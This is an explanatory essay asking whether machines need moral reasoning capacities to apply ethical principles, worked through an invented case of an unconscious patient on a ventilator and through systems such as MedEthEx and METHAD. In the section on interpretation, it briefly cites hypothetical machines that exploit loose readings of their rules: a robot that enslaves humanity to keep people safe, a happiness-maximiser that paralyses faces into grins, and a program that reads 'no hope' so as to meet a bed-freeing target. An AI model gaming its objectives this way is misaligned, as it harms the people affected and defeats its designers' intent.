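# Whether machines need moral reasoning capacities to apply ethical principles

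## What it means for a machine to apply a moral principle

A moral principle is a general statement of what one ought to do or give weight to, such as "respect the patient's autonomous choices". Researchers in machine ethics try to build systems that work from such statements. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 of these systems in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). Philosophers disagree about whether any such system really applies a principle. Some hold that this requires moral reasoning capacities, meaning the abilities to notice morally relevant features, interpret and weigh principles, and revise and justify judgments. Others think that a system without these abilities could still apply principles well enough to advise on a clinical decision, or even to make one.

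In an invented case that will serve as the test, an 80-year-old woman lies unconscious on a ventilator. Some years ago she signed an advance directive, a document stating her treatment wishes in case she could no longer decide. In it she refused "machines if there is no hope of recovery". Her doctors give her a 10% chance of surviving and expect severe disability if she does. Her daughter wants the ventilator withdrawn, but her son wants it to continue. The hospital also has a computer system that can use her records to recommend one course or the other.

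### Four principles and an order of authority

Doctors discussing an ethical case can usually draw on four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy means acting in line with the patient's own choices and values. Beneficence means attending to the patient's welfare. Non-maleficence means inflicting no harm, which in practice involves anticipating the risks of a treatment and keeping them small. Justice means distributing medical resources fairly. All four are prima facie principles, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier one conflicts with it in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress argue that people can use this approach, called principlism, to analyse a case without first settling which grand theory of ethics is true. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues,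 2022) presents METHAD, an advisory program built on autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence.

The principles conflict in the case of the woman on the ventilator. Respect for autonomy supports following her directive, whatever it turns out to mean. Beneficence gives some weight to a one-in-ten chance of more life, and non-maleficence gives some to the burdens she would bear for that chance. Justice may also be relevant if another patient needs the bed.

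Medicine has a usual order of authority for treatment decisions. The patient comes first, provided she has decisional capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate a treatment choice. If she lacks it, doctors turn to her advance directive. The American Medical Association's *Advance Directives* (2022) counts directives among the ways to respect a person's autonomy after she loses capacity. If there is no directive, or it does not fit the situation, a surrogate decides, usually the next of kin or someone named by a court. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Doctors and surrogates use the best-interests standard, choosing the option that is best for the patient, only when nobody knows her wishes.

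Authorities differ on how a directive ranks against the surrogate's judgment. Meier and colleagues, who draw on German and Swiss medical guidance, place a valid directive ahead of the surrogate and hold that doctors should normally follow it unconditionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an orthodox legal view in which a directive is an aid to substituted judgment. Similarly, in the AMA's *Decisions for adult patients who lack capacity*, the surrogate considers the directive together with the patient's views about life, how she made sense of her life story, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures.

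How the directive is classified affects the decision. If it outranks the surrogate, the main remaining question is whether a 10% chance amounts to "no hope of recovery". If it is evidence of what she would have wanted, her children can consider it alongside something she told them last year. If they cannot resolve their disagreement about treatment, the AMA advises doctors to consult an ethics committee.

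### Conforming, following, and acting for reasons

People use the word "apply" for three relations that a computer system in this hospital might have to a principle such as respect for autonomy.

Conforming to a principle means producing the decision it requires, by whatever process. A cash machine that pays out the right sum conforms to the principle that one should give people what one owes them. Following a principle means producing that decision because some representation of the principle guides the process. A trainee bank clerk who counts out the notes with "pay exactly what is owed" in mind follows the principle, even if he has never wondered why the bank has that rule. Acting for the principle's reasons means making the decision because one understands, and is moved by, what makes the principle right. An older clerk does this by counting carefully because the money belongs to the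 customer and a short count would wrong her.

On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the cash machine, the trainee and the older clerk apart by checking the cash they pay out. They differ when a customer leaves her money behind. The machine's response depends on whether an engineer anticipated this. The trainee may think his job is done because he has paid exactly what was owed, while the older clerk runs after the customer.

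The same distinctions apply to the ventilator case. A power cut that stopped the ventilator would conform to the woman's directive, if the directive does rule the ventilator out. A program that looked up the directive and recommended withdrawal because it matched her condition would be following the principle of respect for autonomy. Her daughter acts for the reasons behind the principle if she asks for withdrawal because this is her mother's life and her mother had the right to decide about it.

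Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), drew a related line between robots that act according to ethical principles and robots that act from them. He sorted machines, and people, into four levels:

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has ethical consequences. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Cash machines belong here, and so do the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near.
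- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many situations, and it adjusts general principles to fit them. Moor's illustration comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

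For Moor, acting "from" principles starts with explicit agents, so it plainly covers following a principle. It is less clear whether it also covers acting for the principle's reasons. He writes of future robots that act on the basis of moral understanding. But in an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he also allowed that an explicit agent might merely "act as if it had" general principles, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

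A machine may need very little capacity to follow a moral principle. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that faces an unavoidable crash. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, on the ground that this maximises total happiness and that maximising total happiness is right. They classify the car as a crude explicit ethical agent and think engineers could probably already build a very simple version. If they are right, a machine can follow a principle and still apply it badly.

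Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that an autopilot may not be an agent at all. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker "agents" in Moor's scheme are not agents. Both objections are about the word "agent". Someone who accepts them can still ask whether a given machine has a principle represented in it and whether that representation affects what the machine does.

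How easily we can tell whether a machine is applying a moral principle depends on how it is built. Programmers can write rules by hand, for example that doctors should follow the preference of any adult patient with full decisional capacity. They can train a small model with parts labelled "autonomy" and the like on a few dozen example cases, as with METHAD. Or they can use a language model, a neural network trained on text that produces text, including moral arguments and verdicts. Anyone can read a hand-written rule, and an ethicist can inspect the labelled parts of a small model. The internal units of a large neural network carry no such labels, so a language model's fluent paragraph about autonomy does not by itself show that the principle guided the recommendation that follows.

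The philosopher Kenneth Himma sets a more demanding standard in a definition that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote. A moral agent has the capacities for making free choices, deliberating about what one ought to do, and "understanding and applying moral rules correctly in the paradigm cases". In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, he breaks the knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. The agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without justification. It must recognise the facts that make a rule relevant, for example that firing a loaded gun at someone's head falls under the rule against harm. Finally, it must get the standard cases right, such as recognising that the rule governing murder prohibits setting fire to a person.

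Himma's definition makes correct application a condition of being a moral agent, but not the reverse, so a machine might apply rules correctly without being a moral agent. He is concerned with accountability, meaning who can properly be praised or blamed, and he thinks that all of these capacities presuppose consciousness. The definition also joins "understanding" to "applying", and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a machine could apply rules without understanding them. Finally, the definition requires correct application only in paradigm cases. A system could get every case of arson and shooting right and still be of no help to the doctors of the woman on the ventilator, whose case is far from a paradigm.

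### Three senses of "need"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "need". People who claim that machines need moral reasoning capacities may mean that machines without them will make wrong decisions. They may instead mean that a machine's output, right or wrong, counts as applying a principle only if such capacities produced it. Or they may mean that people should not use a machine without these capacities to apply ethical principles, however good its answers are.

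A pocket calculator shows that these claims can be judged separately. It gets sums right without understanding arithmetic. Philosophers can accept all its answers and still disagree about whether it does arithmetic or only produces marks that people read as arithmetic. Whether someone should use it depends on the occasion, since it is fine for adding up a shop bill but forbidden in a test of mental arithmetic.

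Moor sees no reason why a machine would need consciousness to make correct ethical decisions. A chess program lacks consciousness but plays good chess because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. He would judge a robot's ethical competence much as people judge one another's, by comparing its decisions with human ones or, better, by asking for its justifications. But he treats the appropriate use of such a robot as a separate question. A robot might be competent to choose someone's next meal, but that person could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself. He also allows that people may be so biased or disorganised that a machine should decide, and he suggests the distribution of relief after Hurricane Katrina as an example.

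Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, include part of this distinction in their account of a good clinical decision. They say it must be accurate, meaning that it best fits the relevant values and their weights in the case, and transparent, meaning that patients receive reasons that explain and justify it. They think that an AI system cannot itself take part in the human exchange of justifying a decision to a patient, so they favour using such systems to aid clinicians and oppose using them as replacements. On that view, a machine could make the right decision about the ventilator and still be unsuitable to put in charge. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) find the dispute over whether machines are moral agents confused and of little practical use. They propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally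 assume a morally responsible participant.

The people around the ventilator could each give a different set of answers without contradicting themselves. Suppose the system has a good record and recommends withdrawal. One doctor may trust the recommendation and want it considered, but insist that the machine has only matched patterns and has not applied the principle of respect for autonomy. The son may accept that the recommendation is correct, and even that the machine applied the principle, but still refuse to let it decide because he thinks the decision belongs to the family. A member of the ethics committee may believe that a machine without moral reasoning capacities will go wrong in cases as hard as this one, but be content to use it on easier cases at night, when no committee can meet.

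### The abilities in dispute

Sceptics differ on which ability machines lack. Some point to interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether a 10% chance of life with severe disability is what the woman meant by "no hope of recovery". Some point to weighing her refusal against the chance of survival. Others doubt that a machine would notice what matters, such as an old remark to her son that nobody entered in the record. Moor thought a version of this was the most serious objection to his own project, because ethics depends heavily on common sense and the computers he knew in 2009 worked best in well-defined domains.

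Other objections concern what goes on inside the machine. Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that lets one judge new cases and explain the judgment, and a system might produce the correct verdict on the ventilator without it. Some sceptics think feeling is also required. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects the idea that moral agency requires consciousness. She lists among her opponents philosophers who hold that understanding moral wrongness requires moral emotions, and others who hold that intentionality requires experience. Moor responds to the objection about empathy by suggesting that a robot supplied with a theory of human needs, and of the behaviour that reveals them, might infer what it cannot feel.

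A doctor is also answerable for stopping the ventilator, because the son can ask her why she did it and blame her if her reasons are poor. Engineers can repair or reprogram a faulty machine, which Moor accepts as a limited way of holding it responsible, but many people would not call that answering for a death. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that ethical decisions carry a personal responsibility that nobody can hand over to an app.

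Roughly speaking, interpretation, weighing and noticing bear on whether the decision will be correct. Understanding, feeling and consciousness bear on whether the output counts as applying a principle, and answerability bears on whether anyone should use the machine. These groups can overlap. For example, someone who thinks that people notice suffering through empathy will expect a machine without feeling to get decisions wrong as well.

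## Reading the words of a principle in a new case

The people around the ventilator may all agree that they should respect the woman's wishes and that her directive records them. They still have to decide whether "no hope of recovery" covers a 10% chance of survival with severe disability. "No hope" could mean that recovery is impossible, or only that it is very unlikely. "Recovery" could mean staying alive, or getting back to something like her old life. If she meant staying alive, she has a 10% chance and her refusal may not apply, but if she meant her old life, her chance may be close to zero, and the refusal applies even though she might survive.

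The principle of respect for autonomy supports whichever reading she meant, so it cannot settle which one is right. Several philosophers have argued that no additional rule could settle it either. If so, a machine that works only from explicit rules needs someone else to interpret the words.

### Rules for applying rules

The classic argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Its steps are roughly these:

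1. To apply a general rule, someone must decide whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. The rule itself only states what to do with the cases that fall under it.
3. If a second rule is to settle whether the case falls under the first, someone must decide how the second rule applies to the case, and so on.
4. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules, yet people do manage to apply rules.
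5. So at some point they place a case under a rule without taking guidance from another rule.

Kant called the ability to do this judgment. He remarked that a doctor may know many excellent medical rules and still misapply them, either because he lacks judgment or because he has not had enough practice with examples.

A hospital that tried to do without judgment would soon run into the regress. It might define "no hope" as a chance below 5%. But one specialist puts the woman's chance at 4% and another at 16%, so the hospital adds a rule for averaging estimates from qualified specialists. Then someone asks whether a retired neurologist counts as qualified. These rules may be worth having, but somebody still has to decide how each one applies.

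Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding two each time. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. Everything she has shown him fits his reading as well as hers, and he could misread any explanation she adds. So if grasping a rule always meant interpreting it, any action could count as obeying the rule under some interpretation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the philosopher Saul Kripke took this paradox to be the central problem of *Philosophical Investigations*.

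As the philosopher Roderick Long stresses, Wittgenstein inferred that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people exhibit it when they simply obey the rule. He did not conclude that rule-following is impossible. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* likewise identifies his target as the idea that understanding words always involves a separate act of interpreting them. A nurse who sees "nil by mouth" above a bed usually takes the breakfast tray away without interpreting the sign.

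The woman's phrase is harder than the nurse's sign, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart helps to explain why. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of general words, and he traced it to two limits on the people who make rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are also unsettled for the cases they never pictured. A council that wanted a peaceful park has not decided how much peace to give up for a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Hart added that rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt, because they too consist of general words.

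Hart's account is less sweeping than Wittgenstein's paradox, because it leaves rules a core of clear cases. If the woman were certain to die within days whatever the doctors did, her words would cover her situation. A one-in-ten chance of life with severe disability is a marginal case, and she may never have thought about it. If she hadn't, she had no intention about it for her children, her doctors or a computer to discover. They can ask what she would have said if asked about it, but that is different from what she meant.

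### Moral knowledge without a code

John McDowell thought the difficulty went beyond marginal cases. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he observes that a kind person reliably sees what kindness requires in new situations, and he counts this as knowledge. He uses Wittgenstein's pupil to attack the common assumption that such knowledge must consist in grasping a principle that someone could write down. Even in arithmetic, he argues, people apply a rule alike because they share training and a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He adds that however carefully a thoughtful person wrote out her moral outlook as rules, she would eventually meet a case in which following them mechanically seemed wrong to her, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. McDowell concludes that nobody can codify what she knows.

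The last premise rests on experience, and most people who have served on a committee will find it plausible. But it concerns only rules that people could write down and follow, so it does not rule out a trained system whose verdicts match the kind person's even though nobody can state the principle behind them. Such a system would not refute McDowell either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that a true but enormous generalisation linking natural facts to moral verdicts would not count as a moral principle, partly because it would explain nothing.

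Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. His moral particularism rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. In medicine, the fact that a treatment will prolong a patient's life usually counts in its favour, but it may be part of the case against the treatment if the patient's great fear is a long death attached to machines.

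If Dancy is right, even a prima facie principle such as beneficence is suspect, since it treats a benefit as counting in favour of an act wherever it occurs. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) summarises the view as holding that acting morally is not a matter of applying principles to cases, and that a moral agent is not a person who has principles. On this view, a program that could not apply principles would not be defective for that reason alone, since good doctors do not apply them either, but it would need their sensitivity to context.

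Holism alone does not establish that conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, holism is a claim about what is possible, so some features could still be reasons of the same kind in every actual case. A principle can also include its own conditions: prolonging life counts in favour of a treatment unless the patient has refused to have her life prolonged. Dancy has to reply that no manageable list of conditions would be complete, which is close to McDowell's premise and just as hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that a principle can still be a useful guide even if people need judgment and sensitivity to apply it.

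### Fixed, flexible and learned meanings

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that a machine has to interpret a moral principle to apply it. He thinks each of the usual ways of supplying an interpretation fails, and he calls this problem a trilemma.

Programmers can fix the meanings of a principle's words in advance. To be cautious, they might define treating people merely as means, which Kant forbids, as starting physical force against anyone. The machine would then be forbidden to drag someone off an unsafe bridge. They could add an exception for rescues, but Arvan replies that people have no agreed list of exceptions, and that values such as kindness and friendship may be impossible to reduce to rules.

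Programmers can instead leave the machine some freedom to choose among meanings. People sometimes abuse this freedom. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he did not kill the man but only failed to help him. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer whose first law forbids it to let a human being come to harm decides to enslave humanity to keep people safe. Programmers could rule out that reading, but they would then be fixing the meaning again. Arvan thinks they might also rule out something that would be justified in an extreme emergency, such as an imminent nuclear war.

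The remaining option is to let the machine learn meanings from human behaviour, but it will then learn human failings too, possibly in a magnified form. Arvan's example is a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist and genocidal speech in less than a day. He adds that a machine that agreed with human judgment 99% of the time would be unacceptable if the other 1% included something horrendous.

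All three problems could arise with the woman's directive. A fixed 5% threshold might be wrong for her. A program that was free to interpret "hope" and had a target for freeing beds might choose an interpretation that helped it meet the target. A program trained on the hospital's past decisions would have learned any tendency the doctors had to treat disabled patients as hopeless.

The argument about learned meanings is the weakest of the three, because engineers can train a machine on cases that people have judged with care rather than on whatever people happen to do. Arvan anticipates this objection and replies that bad data and hidden errors would remain, and that nobody can reliably predict what a learning system will do with a new input. These are reasons for caution about any particular system, but they do not show that learning cannot work. Arvan himself thinks the problem can be solved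 by giving machines the capacity and the motivation to imagine different pasts and futures from several people's points of view, so that they aim at the range of meanings a moral community has publicly negotiated. He expects such machines to handle the problem more reliably than people do. His trilemma therefore supports the view that machines need something like moral reasoning.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, start from Wittgenstein and reach a similar position. Their interpretation problem is that any rule can be read in indefinitely many ways, so a clever machine may find a reading that fits the words but that we would never approve. They borrow the example of a machine told to make people happy, which works out that happy people smile and paralyses everyone's face into a grin. Closing such loopholes one at a time does not end the process,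 as the history of sport shows. In the late nineteenth century, American football teams began linking arms in a V-shape in front of the ball carrier and charging down the field. No rule prohibited this or mentioned skill or flair, but the authorities banned the formation because it was dangerous and made the game dull. Badea and Artus infer that people read rules in the light of values outside the rules, and that they sometimes discover those values only when a new tactic threatens them.

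But Badea and Artus also hold that people must always interpret a rule to follow it, an idea Wittgenstein rejected. A weaker version of their problem remains. People can usually follow a rule without interpreting it because they have had similar training and react in similar ways. A machine with a different history may not share those reactions, so an unwanted reading could come as naturally to it as 1,004 did to the pupil.

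Badea and Artus propose giving a machine explicit values, showing it what they mean through examples and feedback, and ranking them above its practical goals. They favour values that depend on other people's reactions, such as "being trusted", because designers can measure these by asking the people concerned. They accept that "trust" and "honesty" can be read in many ways, and think some looseness is useful because it leaves the machine room to improvise. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a machine is more exposed to the interpretation problem the more power it has to affect the world. If a system that advises the woman's doctors misread "no hope", a doctor could still catch the error, but the same misreading might kill her if the system controlled the ventilator.

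### Training as a way to stop the regress

Kant's argument establishes that something other than an explicit rule has to end the chain, but not what that something is. None of the five steps refers to consciousness, feeling or human beings.

According to Wittgenstein, people end the regress through training. They learn to follow signposts in a community that regularly uses them, and afterwards they just go the way the sign points. Most of medicine is like this. A junior doctor who has seen many dying patients alongside a consultant comes to recognise a hopeless case, often before she can say how. If a trained response can stop the regress for her, the regress is no reason to deny that one could stop it for a machine.

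One might object that a trained response is only a habit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems for the view that following a rule is just having a disposition to respond in a certain way. A person's dispositions are finite, whereas a rule such as "add two" covers infinitely many cases. People are also disposed to make systematic mistakes. And a disposition concerns what someone will do, whereas a rule concerns what she ought to do. These problems are serious, but they apply to the junior doctor as much as to a machine. Her experience is limited, she has biases, and finding a case hopeless does not make it so. It helps that colleagues correct her and that she can ask herself whether she was wrong. Engineers can correct a machine by retraining it, but whether it can also question its own response depends on how they built it.

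Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an introductory experiment in which the philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this out. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases, such as Jack killing Jill to make money, and then tested it on 38 more. The network was "relatively good" at telling permissible actions from impermissible ones. But if Jack and Jill did not appear in exactly matching roles in the training cases, it could become biased for or against one sex.

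In later work, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network was tiny, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, one output unit, and 24 units that stored the hidden units' previous values as a kind of working memory. It received each case one phrase at a time: who acted, whether they killed someone or allowed someone to die, who the victim was, and the motive or result. During training, the target was 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini found that the network learned much better if it had to classify each case as it unfolded, and that some networks could not learn the task at all if they classified each case only at the end.

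Guarini then examined how the network grouped the cases internally. In some, a person escaped a burden that someone else had forced on her. These came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about a woman who wakes up connected to a sick violinist who needs her kidneys to survive. The network classified escaping by allowing someone to die as permissible and escaping by killing as impermissible, in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases of each kind. But on one statistical measure of distance between the hidden units' patterns, a killing case of this kind was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini explains that killing pushed the result towards "impermissible" and escape from the burden pushed it towards "permissible", with a strength that could vary. To that extent the network behaved as if it had prima facie principles, although no programmer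 had written any. He took this as evidence against the strongest forms of holism, on which the combination would count only as a whole. The evidence comes from one small network, and he allows that other measures of distance might give different results.

These experiments show that a network can extend a pattern of moral verdicts to new combinations without stated moral rules. They show much less about whether it can read the words of a principle, because a person had already done most of the interpretation. The network's inputs were limited to two people, two acts and fourteen motives and consequences, each supplied as a ready-made phrase. To use it on the ventilator case, someone would first have to decide whether switching off the machine is killing or allowing to die. In the burden cases, that choice alone reversed the verdict. Language models can take ordinary prose instead of such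 phrases, but that does not guarantee steady verdicts when someone alters a case.

*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) notes that the network also could not represent reasons explicitly or offer them to itself or anyone else. Guarini suggests that a further process might do this by drawing on the network's sense of similarity, and Wallach reports that Guarini considers this essential for fuller artificial moral agents. Such a network has part of what people use to stop the regress, a trained sense of which cases are alike, but it cannot notice that a verdict looks wrong and revise it.

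### Specifying the directive

Bioethicists have a method of their own for getting from a general principle to a particular case. Henry Richardson proposed it in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), and Beauchamp and Childress adopted it. To specify a principle is to make it more precise by adding clauses about who should do what, when, how and to whom. Richardson required that the new version stay within the old one, so that anyone who satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one. For the woman on the ventilator, a specification might go as follows:

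- Respect the patient's autonomous choices.
- Respect them by following her advance directive when it is clear and fits her condition.
- Withdraw the ventilator if she has refused machines in a directive and has no hope of recovery.
- Withdraw the ventilator if she has refused machines in a directive and, after a week of treatment, two specialists both put her chance of ever again talking with her family below 5%.

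A doctor can act on the last line. If about one in five survivors with her injuries learn to talk again, her 10% chance of surviving gives her a 2% chance of talking again, and the doctors should withdraw the ventilator. If the hospital had written "surviving" instead of "talking with her family", the relevant figure would be 10%, and the doctors should continue. The medical facts are the same in both versions, but the choice of words depends on a view about what makes life worth having. Another patient might have chosen being free of pain, or living at home.

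Choosing the threshold also requires a value judgment. Withdrawing treatment risks losing a recovery, and continuing risks keeping her on machines for nothing, which she wanted to avoid. If we simply compare the two risks, withdrawing at a 10% chance of recovery makes sense only if losing a recovery is less than nine times as bad as keeping her on a ventilator for nothing. At a 5% chance, the figure is nineteen. Anyone who picks a threshold is in effect making this comparison, though few people have ever thought about it.

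Both versions stay within the original principle, so Richardson's requirement does not settle which to choose. His test for choosing is coherence, meaning that the best specification is the one that fits best with the other norms and judgments we accept on reflection. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) offers a similar account, based on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work. People find out what a principle requires in practice by reading it together with other principles, much as a mathematician can often solve an equation only after adding enough constraints. The article also argues that doctors should do this jointly with patients, whose questions and objections can improve the reasoning. The woman on the ventilator cannot take part, so her children have to report what she said about disability, and they may disagree. The article accepts that the process will not always resolve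 a conflict of values.

Specification moves the remaining judgment to a point where trained people mostly agree. It does not end Kant's regress, since someone still has to decide whether a few slurred words count as talking. But it makes the machine's task much easier, because once a committee has settled on the last line of the specification, a very simple program can apply it by comparing two estimates with a threshold. In the terms of the previous section, the program would follow the principle, and the committee would have done the moral reasoning in advance.

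This works as long as the cases resemble those the committee had in mind. A later patient might have signed the same directive, lost her speech to a stroke years ago, and lived contentedly at home since. Now she has pneumonia and needs a ventilator for ten days, after which her doctors expect her to return to her life at home. Her chance of ever talking with her family again is below 5%, so the program recommends withdrawal. Any doctor who knows her would see that the rule was not meant for her. The program could make an exception only if its designers had foreseen such cases or given it some ability to recognise when a rule does not serve its purpose. Otherwise, someone with that ability has to check its recommendations.

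## Weighing principles by algorithm

A program can apply a rule that a committee has specified in enough detail, but nobody has written such rules for most of the conflicts that come up in a hospital. Doctors then rely on balancing, or judging which of the conflicting principles weighs most in the case. W. D. Ross, who introduced the idea of prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930), offered no method for this beyond intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that intuition lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always claim that the duty supporting it is stronger.

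Two teams tried to replace intuition with a procedure that a computer could learn from examples. Anderson and colleagues built a program called MedEthEx, and in 2022 Meier and colleagues followed with METHAD. Both prototypes are now part of the field's history, but they still bear on the dispute because whatever they achieved, they achieved without any general ability to reason. Neither could read a patient's notes or notice that something was missing from them.

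### A rule learned from four refusals

Anderson and colleagues began with a simpler program, Jeremy, which applied a form of utilitarianism. The user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The team thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as people can. But the theory could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, so they wanted several duties instead, with some way of settling conflicts between them.

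MedEthEx handles a single dilemma. A competent adult has turned down a treatment that her doctor recommends, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change her mind. Treating her by force is not an option, and the team left justice for later work. That leaves three principles, and each of the two actions gets a score on each of them:

- **Non-maleficence.** A score of −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent such harm.
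- **Beneficence.** A score of −2 means that the other action would probably have made the patient's life much better, and +2 means that this one will.
- **Respect for autonomy.** Trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the doctor believes that it is fully autonomous and +1 if she does not.

A fully autonomous refusal is one that the patient makes with enough understanding, without outside pressure such as a lack of money, and without inner constraints such as pain or an irrational fear.

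The team trained the program on four cases, using the judgments of their own ethicist and of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock as the right answers. The scores below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
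| 2. A man refuses a drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
| 4. A man refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

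For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. In Case 1, the differences are −4 for non-maleficence, −4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy. Swapping the two actions produces four counterexamples, in which the first action is worse.

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no counterexample. In MedEthEx, each rule is a set of minimum differences that an action must reach to count as the better one. Case 1 needs only one minimum. No counterexample has an autonomy difference above 2, so the program learned that an advantage of at least 3 on autonomy makes an action better, whatever harm or benefit is at stake. From case 3 it learned that an action is better if it has any advantage on non-maleficence and is no more than 2 points behind on autonomy. Where no counterexample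 ruled it out, the program generalized a rule well beyond the case it came from. The team planned to revise the rule if a new case contradicted it.

Under the four rules, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise she should accept it. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of preventable harm, three levels of lost benefit, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The team used four for training, and the rules covered the remaining 14. This test is less impressive than it sounds, because case 1 was enough to settle all nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous.

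Anderson and colleagues say that simply giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores cannot express how the duties are related, and their own cases support this. In case 3, an advantage of 2 on non-maleficence and 2 on beneficence beats an advantage of 2 on autonomy. If the weights are fixed, doubling every number leaves the winner unchanged, so 4 and 4 should beat 4 on autonomy, and therefore also 3. But in case 1 they lose to 3. No set of fixed weights gives the ethicist's answer in both cases, at least on this scale. The scale could be stretched so that a fully autonomous refusal counts for far more, but then somebody has to choose how far. The rules that the program learned instead let full autonomy override the other duties at this point, without adding up scores.

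Anderson and colleagues regard the learned rule as philosophically interesting because it was derived from judgments about particular cases and matches Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. However, that asymmetry depends on how the ethicist answered the case of the rumours, in which a patient believes something false about a drug that would help him. Many doctors would think it worth spending another five minutes to correct him. If the ethicist had agreed, the program would have had to learn that even a moderate loss of benefit justifies a challenge.

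According to Meier and colleagues, MedEthEx never got past an early prototype, though the Andersons later extended their approach to reminding patients to take their medicine. Work on explicit methods of this kind continues. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) surveys earlier attempts to resolve conflicts between principles, including MedEthEx.

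### How METHAD turns a case into a number

Meier and colleagues wanted to cover many kinds of clinical dilemma. They doubted that logical rules would be adequate, because such rules treat statements as simply true or false, while ethics committees weigh matters of degree, and covering every combination of factors would take a very long list of rules. Large neural networks need huge numbers of examples, and their units are unlabelled. The team chose a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a small network of named concepts joined by weighted links. A program repeatedly updates the values of the concepts until they stabilise.

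A METHAD user first answers 20 questions. Some concern the patient's present health and what will happen without the treatment. For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life and how likely that is, and sets a slider to show whether the patient cares more about length or quality. For non-maleficence, the user enters how much the treatment might shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk. For autonomy, the user enters whether the patient is an adult, whether her decisional capacity is full, moderate, marginal or absent, how well any advance directive fits the decision, and how much the surrogate knows about her wishes.

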